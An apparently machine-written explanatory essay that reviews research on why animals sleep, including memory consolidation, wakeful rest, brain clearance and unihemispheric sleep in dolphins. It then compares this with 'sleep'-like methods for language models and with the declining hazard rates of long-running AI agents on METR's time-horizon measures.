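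Most of the studies were far too small to measure such an effect. If the true effect is 0.277, the average study of sleep loss after learning had about a 14 percent chance of detecting it, a figure known as its statistical power. Small studies that do reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large difference can pass the threshold. The studies that described their participants most fully, including whether they had excluded people with sleep disorders, showed no clear effect. The studies of sleep loss before learning had an average power of about 55 percent, still well below the 80 percent researchers usually aim for.

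Recovery sleep reduced the deficit by more than half. This could mean that the hippocampus keeps new memories until it can next consolidate them, so a missed night only delays consolidation. But people who have caught up on sleep are also less tired during the test, and by then both groups have had time awake to take in other material that could interfere with the memory. The remaining deficit of 0.176 is harder to attribute to tiredness.

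The larger effect of losing sleep before learning fits the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that sleepless people often lapse in attention and can't remember words they never properly took in. Few of these studies let people recover before the test, so tiredness could have affected their recall too. Newbury and colleagues cite other research that gives the hypothesis some support. Brain scans showed disrupted activity in the hippocampus when sleepless people tried to learn, and in another study people's ability to learn declined over six hours awake and recovered after a nap. But a nap also makes people more alert, so the nap result can't easily distinguish between the two explanations.

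### Does it have to be sleep?

Sleep might help memory in at least three ways. Its role could be passive, preventing people from learning anything that would interfere with what they already know. It could be permissive, giving the brain a quiet period for a kind of consolidation that can also happen while people are awake. Or it could be active, with processes specific to sleep that strengthen memories. If the permissive view is right, memory needs an *offline phase*, and sleep is one way to provide it. During an offline phase, a learner processes what it has stored and takes in little or nothing new.

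Quiet rest while awake has much in common with sleep. *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* (Humiston, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) lists these shared features: less input from the senses, slower brain rhythms, ripples in the hippocampus and lower levels of the chemical messenger acetylcholine than during active waking. Spindles, however, occur only in sleep.

In a typical test of wakeful rest, people hear a story or a list of words and immediately recall as much as they can. They spend about ten minutes either sitting quietly or doing a task such as spotting the differences between two pictures, then recall the material again. Parra, Zhang and Radvansky (2026), in *Should we all just take 10?*, pooled 142 effects from 51 such studies. Rest improved memory by 0.34 standard deviations overall, but the benefit varied widely between groups. It was 1.18 standard deviations for patients with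 amnesia, 0.57 for healthy older adults, and only 0.20 for young and middle-aged adults, or 0.15 without outliers.

After a rest, a person with amnesia who would normally score in the middle of their group would beat about 88 out of 100 patients who had done a task instead. For a young adult, the equivalent number would be about 58. Parra and colleagues suggest that people with weaker memories benefit more because interruptions do more damage to what they have just learned. The patient studies were small, averaging 14 people, and showed signs of publication bias, so the figure of 1.18 is probably too high.

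Rest could help memory without any consolidation. People might use it to rehearse the words, although this is unlikely to explain why patients with severe amnesia retained stories after an hour of rest, or why people remembered routes that are hard to put into words. Rest may also do nothing by itself, and the picture task may do harm by adding material that interferes with recall. In one experiment with patients, a quiet period before learning, when there was nothing yet to consolidate, also seemed to help, but later unpublished experiments did not find this. For healthy adults, the benefit of rest nearly disappeared (0.07) in studies that added another distracting task before the final test. If rest had made the memories more stable, they should have survived a couple of minutes of distraction, so this result counts somewhat against the consolidation explanation, though it comes from an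 exploratory analysis.

Humiston and colleagues tried to replicate their laboratory's earlier finding that 15 minutes of rest improved memory for a short story. They published their plan in advance and tested 31 people, who forgot about half a detail whether they rested or played a computer game. When the researchers combined this result with earlier studies, rest still improved memory, with an effect size of 0.38, larger than the later estimate for young and middle-aged adults. People who said they often daydreamed forgot more during the rest, which suggests that thinking about other things can also interfere with memory.

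The 0.20 for rest comes from comparing a few minutes' rest with a few minutes' activity, usually with a test soon afterwards, while the 0.277 for sleep comes from comparing a whole night asleep with a night awake. The two figures therefore don't show that ten minutes of rest is nearly as good as a night's sleep. The rest studies do make it less likely that memory consolidation requires sleep as such, but they don't test whether someone could rest quietly every day, never sleep, and still build up knowledge over a year.

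### Does sleep make memories more stable?

If sleep consolidates a memory rather than only keeping other information out, new learning should do less damage to that memory after sleep. Jeffrey Ellenbogen and colleagues tested this in *Interfering with Theories of Sleep and Memory* (2006). People learned word pairs such as "blanket–village", then returned 12 hours later, after either an ordinary day awake or a night that included sleep. Half of them then learned conflicting pairs, such as "blanket–rubber", before trying to recall the original ones. The conflicting pairs did much less damage to the memories of people who had slept. The result became some of the main evidence that sleep does more than keep other information out, although each of the four groups had only 12 people.

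Two larger replications did not reproduce this result. Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, tested 97 students using the design of a follow-up study by Ellenbogen's group. Before learning the conflicting pairs, students who had slept remembered 73 percent of the words and those who had stayed awake remembered 62 percent. Learning the conflicting pairs lowered recall by about 17 percentage points among the sleepers and about 15 among the others. So sleep helped the students remember, but there was no sign that it protected their memories from interference.

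Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023), in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, repeated the original 2006 experiment with 120 students over video calls and replicated its result. Students who slept recalled 97 percent of the words when there were no conflicting pairs, compared with 95 percent for those who stayed awake. The gap was much larger with conflicting pairs, at 78 percent compared with 54 percent.

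The disagreement may arise because the students in the successful replication had practised each pair until they had recalled it correctly three times. Without interference almost everyone scored close to 100 percent, so the scores could not show any advantage from sleep. Two students might both recall "village", one easily and one only just. They would get the same score until a conflicting pair made recall harder, and then only the student with the stronger memory would succeed. Sleep might therefore have made the memories stronger from the start without giving them any special resistance to interference. Bailes and colleagues required only one correct answer per pair, so scores could differ before the conflicting pairs were introduced, and the sleepers were already ahead at that point.

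Abel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out a second one: the people who learned the conflicting pairs also waited longer before their test. Bäuml and colleagues avoided both problems in another large experiment and found no protection, though they used lists of words in categories instead of pairs. Abel and colleagues think several laboratories will have to run the experiment together to settle the question. For now, the evidence that sleep makes memories resistant to new learning is weak, weaker than the evidence that people remember somewhat more after sleeping.

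### Repair and maintenance

Memory can't be the only reason for sleep, because severe sleep loss affects much more than memory. One popular idea is that the sleeping brain cleans itself. In *Sleep Drives Metabolite Clearance from the Adult Brain* (2013), Lulu Xie and colleagues reported that the space between brain cells in mice grew by about 60 percent during sleep, which would let fluid flow through more easily. The sleeping mice also cleared injected amyloid-beta, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, about twice as fast as waking mice did.

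Eleven years later, Andawei Miao and colleagues found the opposite in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia* (2024). They injected a fluorescent dye into the brains of mice and tracked how it spread and disappeared. Clearance was about 30 percent lower in sleeping mice than in awake ones, and about 50 percent lower under anaesthesia. The two research teams used different substances and measured their movement differently, and a small dye molecule may not leave the brain by the same route as a protein. Until someone explains the conflicting results, cleaning is a weak argument that brains have to sleep.

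Sleep may also help neurons repair their DNA. In *Sleep increases chromosome dynamics to enable reduction of accumulating DNA damage in single neurons* (2019), David Zada and colleagues watched chromosomes in the neurons of young zebrafish, which are transparent. DNA breaks built up while the fish were awake and decreased during sleep, when the chromosomes moved more. A follow-up, *Parp1 promotes sleep, which enhances DNA repair in neurons* (2021), found that a protein that detects DNA damage also makes the fish sleep, which would give neurons a way to trigger sleep when they need repairs. Cells also repair DNA while an animal is awake, but the findings suggest that sleep lets them catch up.

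Another recent line of work concerns mitochondria, the parts of a cell that pass electrons from food along a chain of proteins to oxygen and use the energy released to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, compared gene activity in single brain cells from rested and sleep-deprived fruit flies. In a small group of neurons that control sleep, the genes that became more active after sleep loss were almost all involved in producing energy. The mitochondria in these neurons had also fragmented, but recovered after the flies slept.

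*Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep* (Sarnataro, 2025) explains why this might happen. While a fly is awake, other neurons keep its sleep-control neurons quiet, which therefore use little ATP. Food still supplies electrons, so more enter the mitochondria than the cell needs, and some leak out and react with oxygen. The products of these reactions damage fats in the cell's membranes. A 2026 follow-up, *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure*, describes how the neurons detect fragments of the damaged fats and become more active, which sends the fly to sleep.

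This is an unusually complete account of how a body might measure its need for sleep, but it does not establish why sleep is needed. The leaking electrons could be the harm that sleep evolved to limit, or they could just be a convenient signal of time spent awake, in which case stopping the leak would not remove the need for sleep. The detailed mechanism comes from fruit flies, and how much of it applies to people is unknown.

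### Sleep without a brain, or with half of one

Some animals sleep without a brain. Ravi Nath and colleagues (2017), in *The Jellyfish Cassiopea Exhibits a Sleep-like State*, studied a jellyfish that lies upside down on the sea floor and has only a loose network of nerves. At night it pulses less often and reacts more slowly when researchers remove the surface beneath it. After a disturbed night it is less active the next day, as if making up for lost rest. Hiroyuki Kanaya and colleagues reported similar behaviour in Hydra, a tiny freshwater relative of jellyfish, in *A sleep-like state in Hydra unravels conserved sleep mechanisms during the evolutionary development of the central nervous system* (2020).

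Neither animal has a hippocampus or a cortex, so moving memories between the two can't be why they sleep. If their sleep shares an origin with that of mammals, sleep probably first served a more basic purpose, such as protecting cells or saving energy, and mammals later came to use it for memory too. A jellyfish's nerve network could still have synapses that need weakening, though, so these animals don't rule out every explanation based on learning.

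Dolphins have to keep swimming to the surface to breathe, even while they sleep. Lev Mukhametov and colleagues recorded their brain waves in *Interhemispheric asymmetry of the electroencephalographic sleep patterns in dolphins* (1977) and found that one half of the brain shows the slow waves of deep sleep while the other half stays awake. The halves take turns. When researchers later prevented only one half from sleeping, only that half made up for the lost sleep. At least part of the need for deep sleep therefore seems to build up separately in each half.

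Sleeping this way lets dolphins keep watch for days. In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption or Cognitive Impairment* (2012), Brian Branstetter and colleagues trained two dolphins to report targets detected by sonar at any hour. Both worked for five days at a time, and one continued for 15 days, with no overall decline in accuracy. That dolphin's duty cycle for the task was close to 100 percent, even though both halves of its brain presumably had to sleep. An animal whose every part needs rest can therefore still work without a break if its parts can rest at different times.

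### Which needs depend on living tissue?

One way to sort the proposed functions of sleep is by whether a brain would still need them if it stored the same information in a material that never wore out. It would not need waste clearance, DNA repair or the protection of mitochondria. These deal with by-products of metabolism or damage inside cells, and even an animal that learned nothing all day would need them. Saving energy is also mainly a need of living tissue, because an animal has to find its food and often can't find any in the dark. Other physical systems need maintenance of their own, but they would not have these particular problems.

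Memory consolidation addresses a conflict between learning quickly and preserving older knowledge. The conflict arises because the same connections store many memories, so a more durable material would not remove it. A learner with unlimited separate storage could avoid the conflict by keeping every experience in its own place, but it would still have to combine those experiences to learn that most birds fly and penguins don't. Any learner with limited shared storage needs some way to add new knowledge without losing the old. The brain apparently does this through replay, and engineers have tried artificial versions of it.

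Synaptic homeostasis belongs partly in each group. Strong synapses use energy and take up space, which are problems for living tissue. The neuron that cannot distinguish toast from smoke has a different problem, which is that its inputs have become too strong. The same thing could happen in any system that learns by strengthening shared connections and cannot weaken them.

A learner could need to consolidate its memories without needing to sleep. Brains seem to do much of this work offline partly because the same neurons handle new experience and old memories, and doing both at once could mix them up. A learner with separate parts for the two jobs might consolidate its memories without ever having to stop working, though the processing would still take time and energy.

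## Does a machine that learns need something like sleep?

A language model whose weights stay fixed does not need sleep to consolidate memories, because it forms no lasting ones. Nothing the billing agent reads can damage its older knowledge.

For the same reason, the model keeps nothing from its context once that context ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people cannot form new lasting memories but still remember the last few moments and their life before the condition began. A language model similarly has only what it learned in training and whatever fits in its context window.

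A harness can make up for some of this by saving notes, much as a person with amnesia can keep a diary. But the model has to reread the notes every time, they take up room in the context, and they are a poor substitute for a learned skill such as speaking a language. Getting past these limits requires the weights to change with experience. The obvious way to change them is more training, which tends to damage what the model already knew.

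### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Suppose a small program predicts how many days late customers pay. Its prediction is *a* + *s* for customer A and *b* + *s* for customer B. All three weights start at 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error, so the two weights in a prediction always change by equal amounts.

Customer A pays 4 days late. Training on A raises *a* and *s* to 2 each, which makes the prediction correct. Customer B pays 8 days late. The program already predicts 2 for B because of the shared weight *s*, so training adds the missing 6 by raising *b* and *s* by 3 each. Now *b* is 3, *s* is 5, and the prediction for B is correct. But the prediction for A has risen from 4 to 7, although A still pays 4 days late.

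The program could represent both facts. With *a* = 0, *b* = 4 and *s* = 4, it would predict 4 and 8, and it would have reached these weights if training had alternated between the two customers. The error comes from learning the tasks one after the other.

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a network that learned sums with the number one, then forgot them when it learned sums with the number two. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (González et al., 2020) lists the usual remedies. Engineers can retrain the network on all its old examples along with the new ones, train a second network to produce imitations of the old examples, or freeze the weights that matter most for the old task. In the late-payment program, freezing *s* at 2 would force *b* up to 6, and both predictions would be right. But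 freezing more weights after every task leaves the network with fewer to learn with.

### Replay in machines

The theory of complementary learning systems, in which a fast-learning hippocampus trains a slow-learning cortex, came partly from this behaviour of artificial networks. In their 1995 paper, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly trained a network on facts about plants and animals and then introduced the penguin. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples slowed the learning but did little damage. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers first understood mixed training as an approximation of what the brain might be doing during sleep.

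Engineers had a similar technique by then. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin described *experience replay*, in which a program that learns by trial and error stores its experiences and later trains on them again. DeepMind used it in 2015 for a program that learned to play Atari games. The program trained on random samples of its past moves while it kept playing, so its replay had no separate offline phase.

Storing old examples takes space, and sometimes nobody has kept them. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) report in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* that a network can instead train on imitations of its old examples, and that this is a surprisingly efficient way to prevent forgetting on toy problems.

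Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, went further and showed the network no old examples, real or imitated. After each new task, they fed it random noise in which each pixel was bright about as often as it had been across all the earlier training images. The noise set off activity in the network. A simple rule then strengthened the connection from one neuron to the next if the first fired and then the second did, and weakened it if the second fired without the first.

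The first test used four tiny images, which the network learned in two pairs. When images from different pairs shared fewer than 12 pixels, the network learned both pairs. With more overlap, it forgot the first pair, but the sleep-like phase restored that memory if the overlap was no more than about 16 pixels. The phase worked mainly by weakening connections that made the old images trigger the new answers, which is close to what Tononi and Cirelli think sleep does to synapses.

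They then tested larger networks on ten kinds of image, two kinds at a time. The table gives the average percentage of images from all ten kinds that the network classified correctly at the end.

| Training method | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair after another | 19 | 19 |
| Protecting important weights (elastic weight consolidation) | 20 | 19 |
| Steering updates away from old tasks (orthogonal weight modification) | 77 | 34 |
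| Sleep-like replay | 48 | 45 |
| Keeping 0.75 percent of the old examples | 80 | 39 |
| Keeping 0.75 percent, plus sleep-like replay | 86 | 58 |
| All pairs at once | 98 | 72 |

Without any remedy, the network scores about what it would get by recognising only the last pair. Sleep-like replay more than doubles that score. Tadros and colleagues write that orthogonal weight modification does slightly better than their method on most tasks, but on the digits it does better by 29 points. Keeping fewer than one in a hundred old examples also beats sleep-like replay on the digits. On the photographs, sleep-like replay does better than either method.

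Noise can also bring back a task the network seemed to have lost, so some of the old knowledge must still be in the weights. In the late-payment program, for example, training on customer B makes the prediction for A wrong but leaves *a* at 2.

### Moving recent knowledge into new weights

Behrouz and colleagues apply these ideas to language models. Their model has a chain of memory blocks that update their weights at different intervals, for instance every 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. A fast block learns recent material quickly but soon overwrites it. Just before the overwriting, the model enters a sleep phase and stops taking in new text.

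The model first calculates the fast block's next update without applying it. It then opens a small set of unused weights in the next, slower block. The model before the update serves as the teacher, and the same model with the pending update and the new weights serves as the student. Training changes only the new weights and continues until the student's output matches the teacher's. The model then applies the update and clears what earlier sleeps had added to the fast block. This resembles freezing *s* in the late-payment program and giving each new customer a fresh weight.

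In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training texts about the new material, also drawing on a randomly chosen part of its stored knowledge to look for connections. Separate copies of the model train on the most promising texts, and the model receives a reward for each text that improves a copy's score on a test. The method therefore requires a test, and an agent that has spent a week on someone's billing software may not have one that measures what it should have learned.

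In one test of whether the model can absorb facts, it studies a passage and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Before training on the passage, it gets 31.9 percent right, presumably from what it already knew. Ordinary training raises this to 33.4 percent. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also learns to write its own training material, reaches 46.7 percent, and the best version of the sleep method reaches 48.9 percent, or 35.7 percent without the dreaming stage. When the model studies 200 passages in one run, ordinary training gives 32.0 percent, SEAL 43.2 percent, sleep 46.2 percent, and sleep without dreaming 36.2 percent.

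So consolidation without dreaming adds only two to four points to ordinary training. Most of the gain comes from training texts that the model writes itself, which SEAL had already introduced. The sleep method's lead over SEAL is slightly larger with 200 passages (3.0 points) than with one (2.2 points). This would be expected if the method reduces interference, but the difference is small.

The results on mathematics are similarly modest. An eight-billion-parameter model scores 79.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, compared with 76.6 percent for the best rival method. The exam has 30 questions, so the gap is less than one question, although averaging over 16 attempts makes the scores steadier. Without the newly opened weights, the model scores 78.2 percent. On visual puzzles, the sleep method succeeds 80 percent of the time and SEAL 72.5 percent, but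 the test used only eight puzzles, from a set the researchers had filtered to remove unsolvable ones.

A translation experiment tests forgetting more directly. The model learned to translate into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its original training. When an ordinary model learned the two languages one after the other, it lost most of what it had gained. Versions with sleep kept more, and the version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. With standard further training, the model forgot at least one language badly. This is good evidence that the method protects recent knowledge from being lost during later learning. Two languages are a short sequence, though, compared with the thousands of such steps in a worker's career.

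Opening new weights also only postpones the problem. The faster blocks can clear their additions after passing the knowledge on, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass it. Behrouz and colleagues suggest that engineers can build in the extra weights from the start and keep them switched off until a sleep phase needs them. A system that kept learning for years would presumably use up this reserve, and would then have to add more weights, compress its stored knowledge or start overwriting it.

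### Going over recent text again

Two other papers from 2026, both led by Sangyun Lee, use "sleep" for a much briefer process that can happen many times in one conversation and does not change the trained weights.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) studies models with two kinds of short-term memory. One is the usual store of keys and values for each recent token, which is accurate but grows with the text. The other is a set of *fast weights*, a fixed-size table of numbers that the model revises as it reads. When the context window fills up, the model pauses and goes over the text several times, improving the fast weights with each pass. It then deletes the keys and values and reads on. Later it must answer questions about that text from the fast weights alone.

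The first test uses Rule 110, a simple procedure for turning one row of ones and zeros into the next. The model reads four rows of 24 digits and has to give the first digit of each row after 32 steps. It can easily store four rows, so any failure comes from too little calculation rather than too little space. A model that went over the input once was right about 10 percent of the time, close to guessing, even after nearly five billion tokens of training. Two passes raised this to about 20 percent, and three or four passes raised it to more than 30 percent.

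In another test, the model reads a scrambled list of links between up to 75 points and must identify the point reached after following a given number of them. The extra passes helped most on long routes. On routes of 16 links, only the model with four passes began to improve within the training budget.

Extra passes also improved scores on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant details. Jet-Nemotron, a two-billion-parameter model, went from 74 to 81 percent on problems with six operations when it made six passes instead of one, and from 35 to 39 percent on problems with eight. Ouro, a smaller model whose original training already involved repeated passes, went from 42 to 62 percent on the six-operation problems and from 21 to 27 percent on the eight-operation ones with four passes. With a much shorter window of 512 tokens, extra passes raised Ouro's score on problems with only two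 operations from 60 to 91 percent, so they also help the model find and store the relevant facts.

The test conditions favour sleep. The models had to answer immediately, whereas today's language models usually reason in text first. Each model also trained on the same number of tokens, although training with four passes processes tokens at roughly a quarter of the speed. The experiments do not show what the single-pass model would have achieved with four times the training.

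In a follow-up paper, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on ordinary transformers, the design behind most language models, without deleting anything. Their model generates 256 tokens as usual, then makes one or three more passes over them to revise the keys and values it stored. On these extra passes, each token can draw on later tokens in the same stretch, which is impossible while the model is still writing them. A learned gate controls how much of each old entry to keep.

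The largest models had 1.2 billion parameters, small by current standards. The researchers tested them on code from 13 software projects begun in 2025, after the training data was released. With one extra pass, a model predicted the code as well as the ordinary model did from 2.10 times less preceding text, and with three extra passes, from 2.39 times less. The models with sleep did worse than the ordinary model over the first few hundred tokens but better as the context grew. They were also better at learning an arbitrary rule from examples, such as labelling positive and negative film reviews "bar" and "foo".

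Again, the models with sleep used two or four times as much computing in training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the extra computing is justified for a model that many people will use. A larger model would also learn better from its context, but it would be slower and use more computing for every token it generated.

In both papers, sleep improves how a model handles the text in front of it. In the first, the fast weights start at zero for each new sequence, so unless someone saves the state, a model that has slept a hundred times in one conversation begins the next with no memory of it. This is the kind of amnesia that Behrouz and colleagues set out to solve.

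### Reorganising notes

A third group, of two methods, leaves the model unchanged and improves the text it will read. An assistant often has its background material long before anyone asks a question. A coding assistant, for example, has the code overnight. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) use this time to prompt the model to draw inferences from the material and write a new version of it, which replaces the original when a question arrives.

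In one experiment, a model read and rewrote the background to each mathematics problem before it saw the question. It then needed about a fifth as many tokens to answer with the same accuracy as without this preparation. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on one set of problems and 18 percent on another. The method worked best when the question was easy to guess from the background. When the model could use many tokens to answer, preparation made it slightly less accurate on the easier set, perhaps because the rewritten background contained distracting inferences.

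Whether preparation saves money depends on the relative prices of tokens generated in advance and tokens generated while a user waits. Lin and colleagues assume that the latter cost ten times as much. If preparation cuts an answer from *T* tokens to *T*/5, it saves 0.8*T* expensive tokens, enough to pay for 8*T* cheap ones. At equal prices, the saving would pay for only 0.8*T* tokens of preparation, which would rarely be worthwhile for a single question. Several questions about the same background can share one preparation. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 under the same price assumption.

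The dreaming feature that Anthropic launched in May 2026 does something similar for an agent's notes, and has little in common with the training stage of the same name. The notes that agents write as they work accumulate duplicates and contradictions over many sessions. According to *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, a dream reads the existing notes and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then produces a new set with the duplicates merged and the outdated entries replaced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) contrasts dreaming, which can combine what several agents have learned, with compaction, which works within a single conversation.

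The evidence that it helps is thin. Anthropic, the vendor, reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by its customer Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The announcement does not give the tasks, the number of trials or the starting rate. A sixfold rise is possible only from a starting rate of about 17 percent or less, so Harvey's agents had been failing at most of the tasks. According to the announcement, the things they learned to remember included workarounds for particular file types. A few such notes could fix many tasks that had all failed for the same reason, but the gain would be much smaller for an agent that already succeeded most of the time.

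### Does the system have to stop?

An agent can keep working during a dream, whereas a person cannot work while asleep. Anthropic describes a dream as a separate job that typically takes minutes to a few hours and never modifies the original notes. The agent can keep using those notes until the new ones are ready, and the customer can inspect the new ones and reject them. Because the job starts from a copy of the old notes, anything the agent writes down in the meantime will presumably be missing from the new set until someone merges it or the next dream includes it.

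The same arrangement should work for weights. One copy of a model could serve customers all day while another trains on the previous day's transcripts, and the operator could switch to the new version once it had passed its tests. In Behrouz and colleagues' method, only the copy that is consolidating has to stop reading new text during the sleep phase. Dolphins do something similar when they sleep with one half of the brain at a time. With copies of a model, one training run can also draw on the experience of all of them.

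The drawback is that what an agent works out at ten in the morning will not be in its weights until the next switch, so it still needs its context or notes before then, just as a person relies on the hippocampus until the cortex has stored the memory. New weights are also harder to check than new notes, because nobody can read the weights to see what has changed. A robot with a single processor and no network connection might still have to pause to update its weights.

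Sleep during a conversation briefly delays it, since the next stretch of text depends on the result. In Lee and colleagues' follow-up, generating text after a long prompt took 2.6 percent longer with one extra pass and 7.6 percent longer with three. A model that generated text around the clock would therefore sleep about 37 minutes a day with one extra pass and an hour and 42 minutes with three, compared with eight hours for a person. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model could also sleep while it waits for a tool or a user, which would hide some of the delay.

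Sleep takes up a much larger share of the model's computing than of its time. With one extra pass, the model processes every token twice, so half of its passes happen during sleep. With three extra passes, three quarters do. Tadros and colleagues report that a sleep-like phase takes about as much computing as training on one more task, which would make it roughly half of the total. The pauses are still short because a chip can process 256 existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

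Those timings come from a small model handling eight conversations at once. A busy service handles many more at once and keeps its chips busier, so the share of time there would probably be closer to the share of computing. The timings also leave out the initial reading of the prompt, which takes roughly twice as long with one extra pass and four times as long with three. This would slow an agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code to change ten lines much more than one that mostly writes.

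Offline work therefore reduces an AI company's capacity even when it causes no downtime. If a quarter of 1,000 chips are consolidating at any moment, the service stays available, but only 750 chips are serving customers. The chips as a group have a duty cycle of 75 percent, not far above the two thirds of the day that people are awake. The company can make up for this by buying more chips, while a person can't add hours to the day. It can also decide how much learning is worth paying for, though most companies currently avoid the question by keeping a model's weights fixed while it is in use.

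### Is "sleep" only a name?

A sceptic could replace "sleep" with "scheduled training" or "extra passes" throughout these papers without changing any of the results. The word covers very different things, and if it means any offline phase, it includes retraining a spam filter every night. Behrouz and colleagues write that sleep-time compute is fundamentally different from their own method despite the similar name, because it summarises text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues originally called their first paper "Language Models Need Sleep", but changed the title to a question when they found it was already taken.

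Behrouz and colleagues would reply that the usual division between training and use does not suit a system that never stops learning, and that such a system needs to alternate between activity and consolidation. But experience replay already lets a program learn from old and new material together while it continues to act.

The comparison with sleep would be stronger if the need for an offline phase built up with use, as it does in animals. In most of these methods, an engineer sets the interval in advance, and nothing in the system measures whether it needs a rest. The closest parallel to that build-up is in Lee and colleagues' follow-up, where the model's lead over an ordinary one jumps after each sleep, then shrinks until the next. The researchers suggest that during sleep the model may prepare for the text it expects next, and that it can anticipate the next few words better than those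 200 tokens later. On that explanation, the lead shrinks because the preparation helps less with later words, and the model is not wearing out, although the pattern resembles a person tiring over the day.

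## Do AI agents get worse the longer they run?

Agents fail more often at long jobs than at short ones, but this alone doesn't mean that they get worse as they run. A longer job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If the billing agent had a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at every step, it would finish a 10-step job about 90 percent of the time and a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time, even though its hundredth step would be as reliable as its first.

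An agent's *hazard rate* is its chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If the agent tires, this rate rises with the time since its last reset and drops again after a reset. In the example above, the rate stays at 1 percent per step however long the agent has been running.

Researchers can measure a hazard rate by recording the step at which each run first fails, as *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does for runs of up to 20 steps. Most tests record only whether the agent finished, so researchers have to infer the hazard rate from how often it finishes tasks of different lengths.

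### The half-life of an agent

If the hazard rate is a constant, *k*, an agent that has worked for a long time is as likely to get through the next hour as one that has just started. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of runs that have not failed by time *t*. In a short interval d*t*, a fraction *k* d*t* of the surviving runs fail, so d*S*/d*t* = −*kS*. Every run starts out working, so *S*(0) = 1 and *S*(*t*) = e^(−*kt*), which is also the formula for radioactive decay. Half the runs survive to the half-life, ln 2/*k*, and half of those survive for another half-life.

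The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks. METR times skilled people on the tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. If the hazard rate is constant, this horizon is the agent's half-life.

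The same model predicts the horizon for any other success rate. An agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length ln(1/*p*)/*k*, so its 80 percent horizon is ln(1/0.8)/ln 2 = 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. Its 90 percent horizon is about a seventh of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

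When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent has to get every one right, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting mistakes. He also pointed out that the human data mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

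### A falling hazard rate

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Under Ord's original model, its 80 percent horizon should be about 0.32 times as long, or at least about 5.2 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports a measured 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours.

A *Weibull curve* can describe this mismatch. Its formula is *S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*b*)^*c*), where *b* sets the timescale and *c* sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if *c* = 1, rises with time if *c* is greater than 1, and falls if *c* is less than 1. For the curve to pass through both of the Mythos figures, (3.1/16)^*c* must equal 0.32, which gives *c* = 0.69 and so a falling hazard rate. If the 50 percent horizon is really longer than 16 hours, *c* is even lower.

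By then, a new analysis of METR's data had already changed Ord's mind, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analysis put the shape parameter significantly below 1 for every model, typically at about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of fatigue, because an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task.

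The Mythos figures are a weak basis for any precise claim. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, in which only 31 of 228 tasks last eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Both horizons also come from one fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements.

These figures are already out of date. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay using data from OpenAI and Google, argues that such figures greatly overstate what agents manage in the messier work of real research. But a longer horizon doesn't by itself show whether an agent gets worse as it runs,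 since halving a constant hazard rate would double the horizon.

### Why agents could still be tiring

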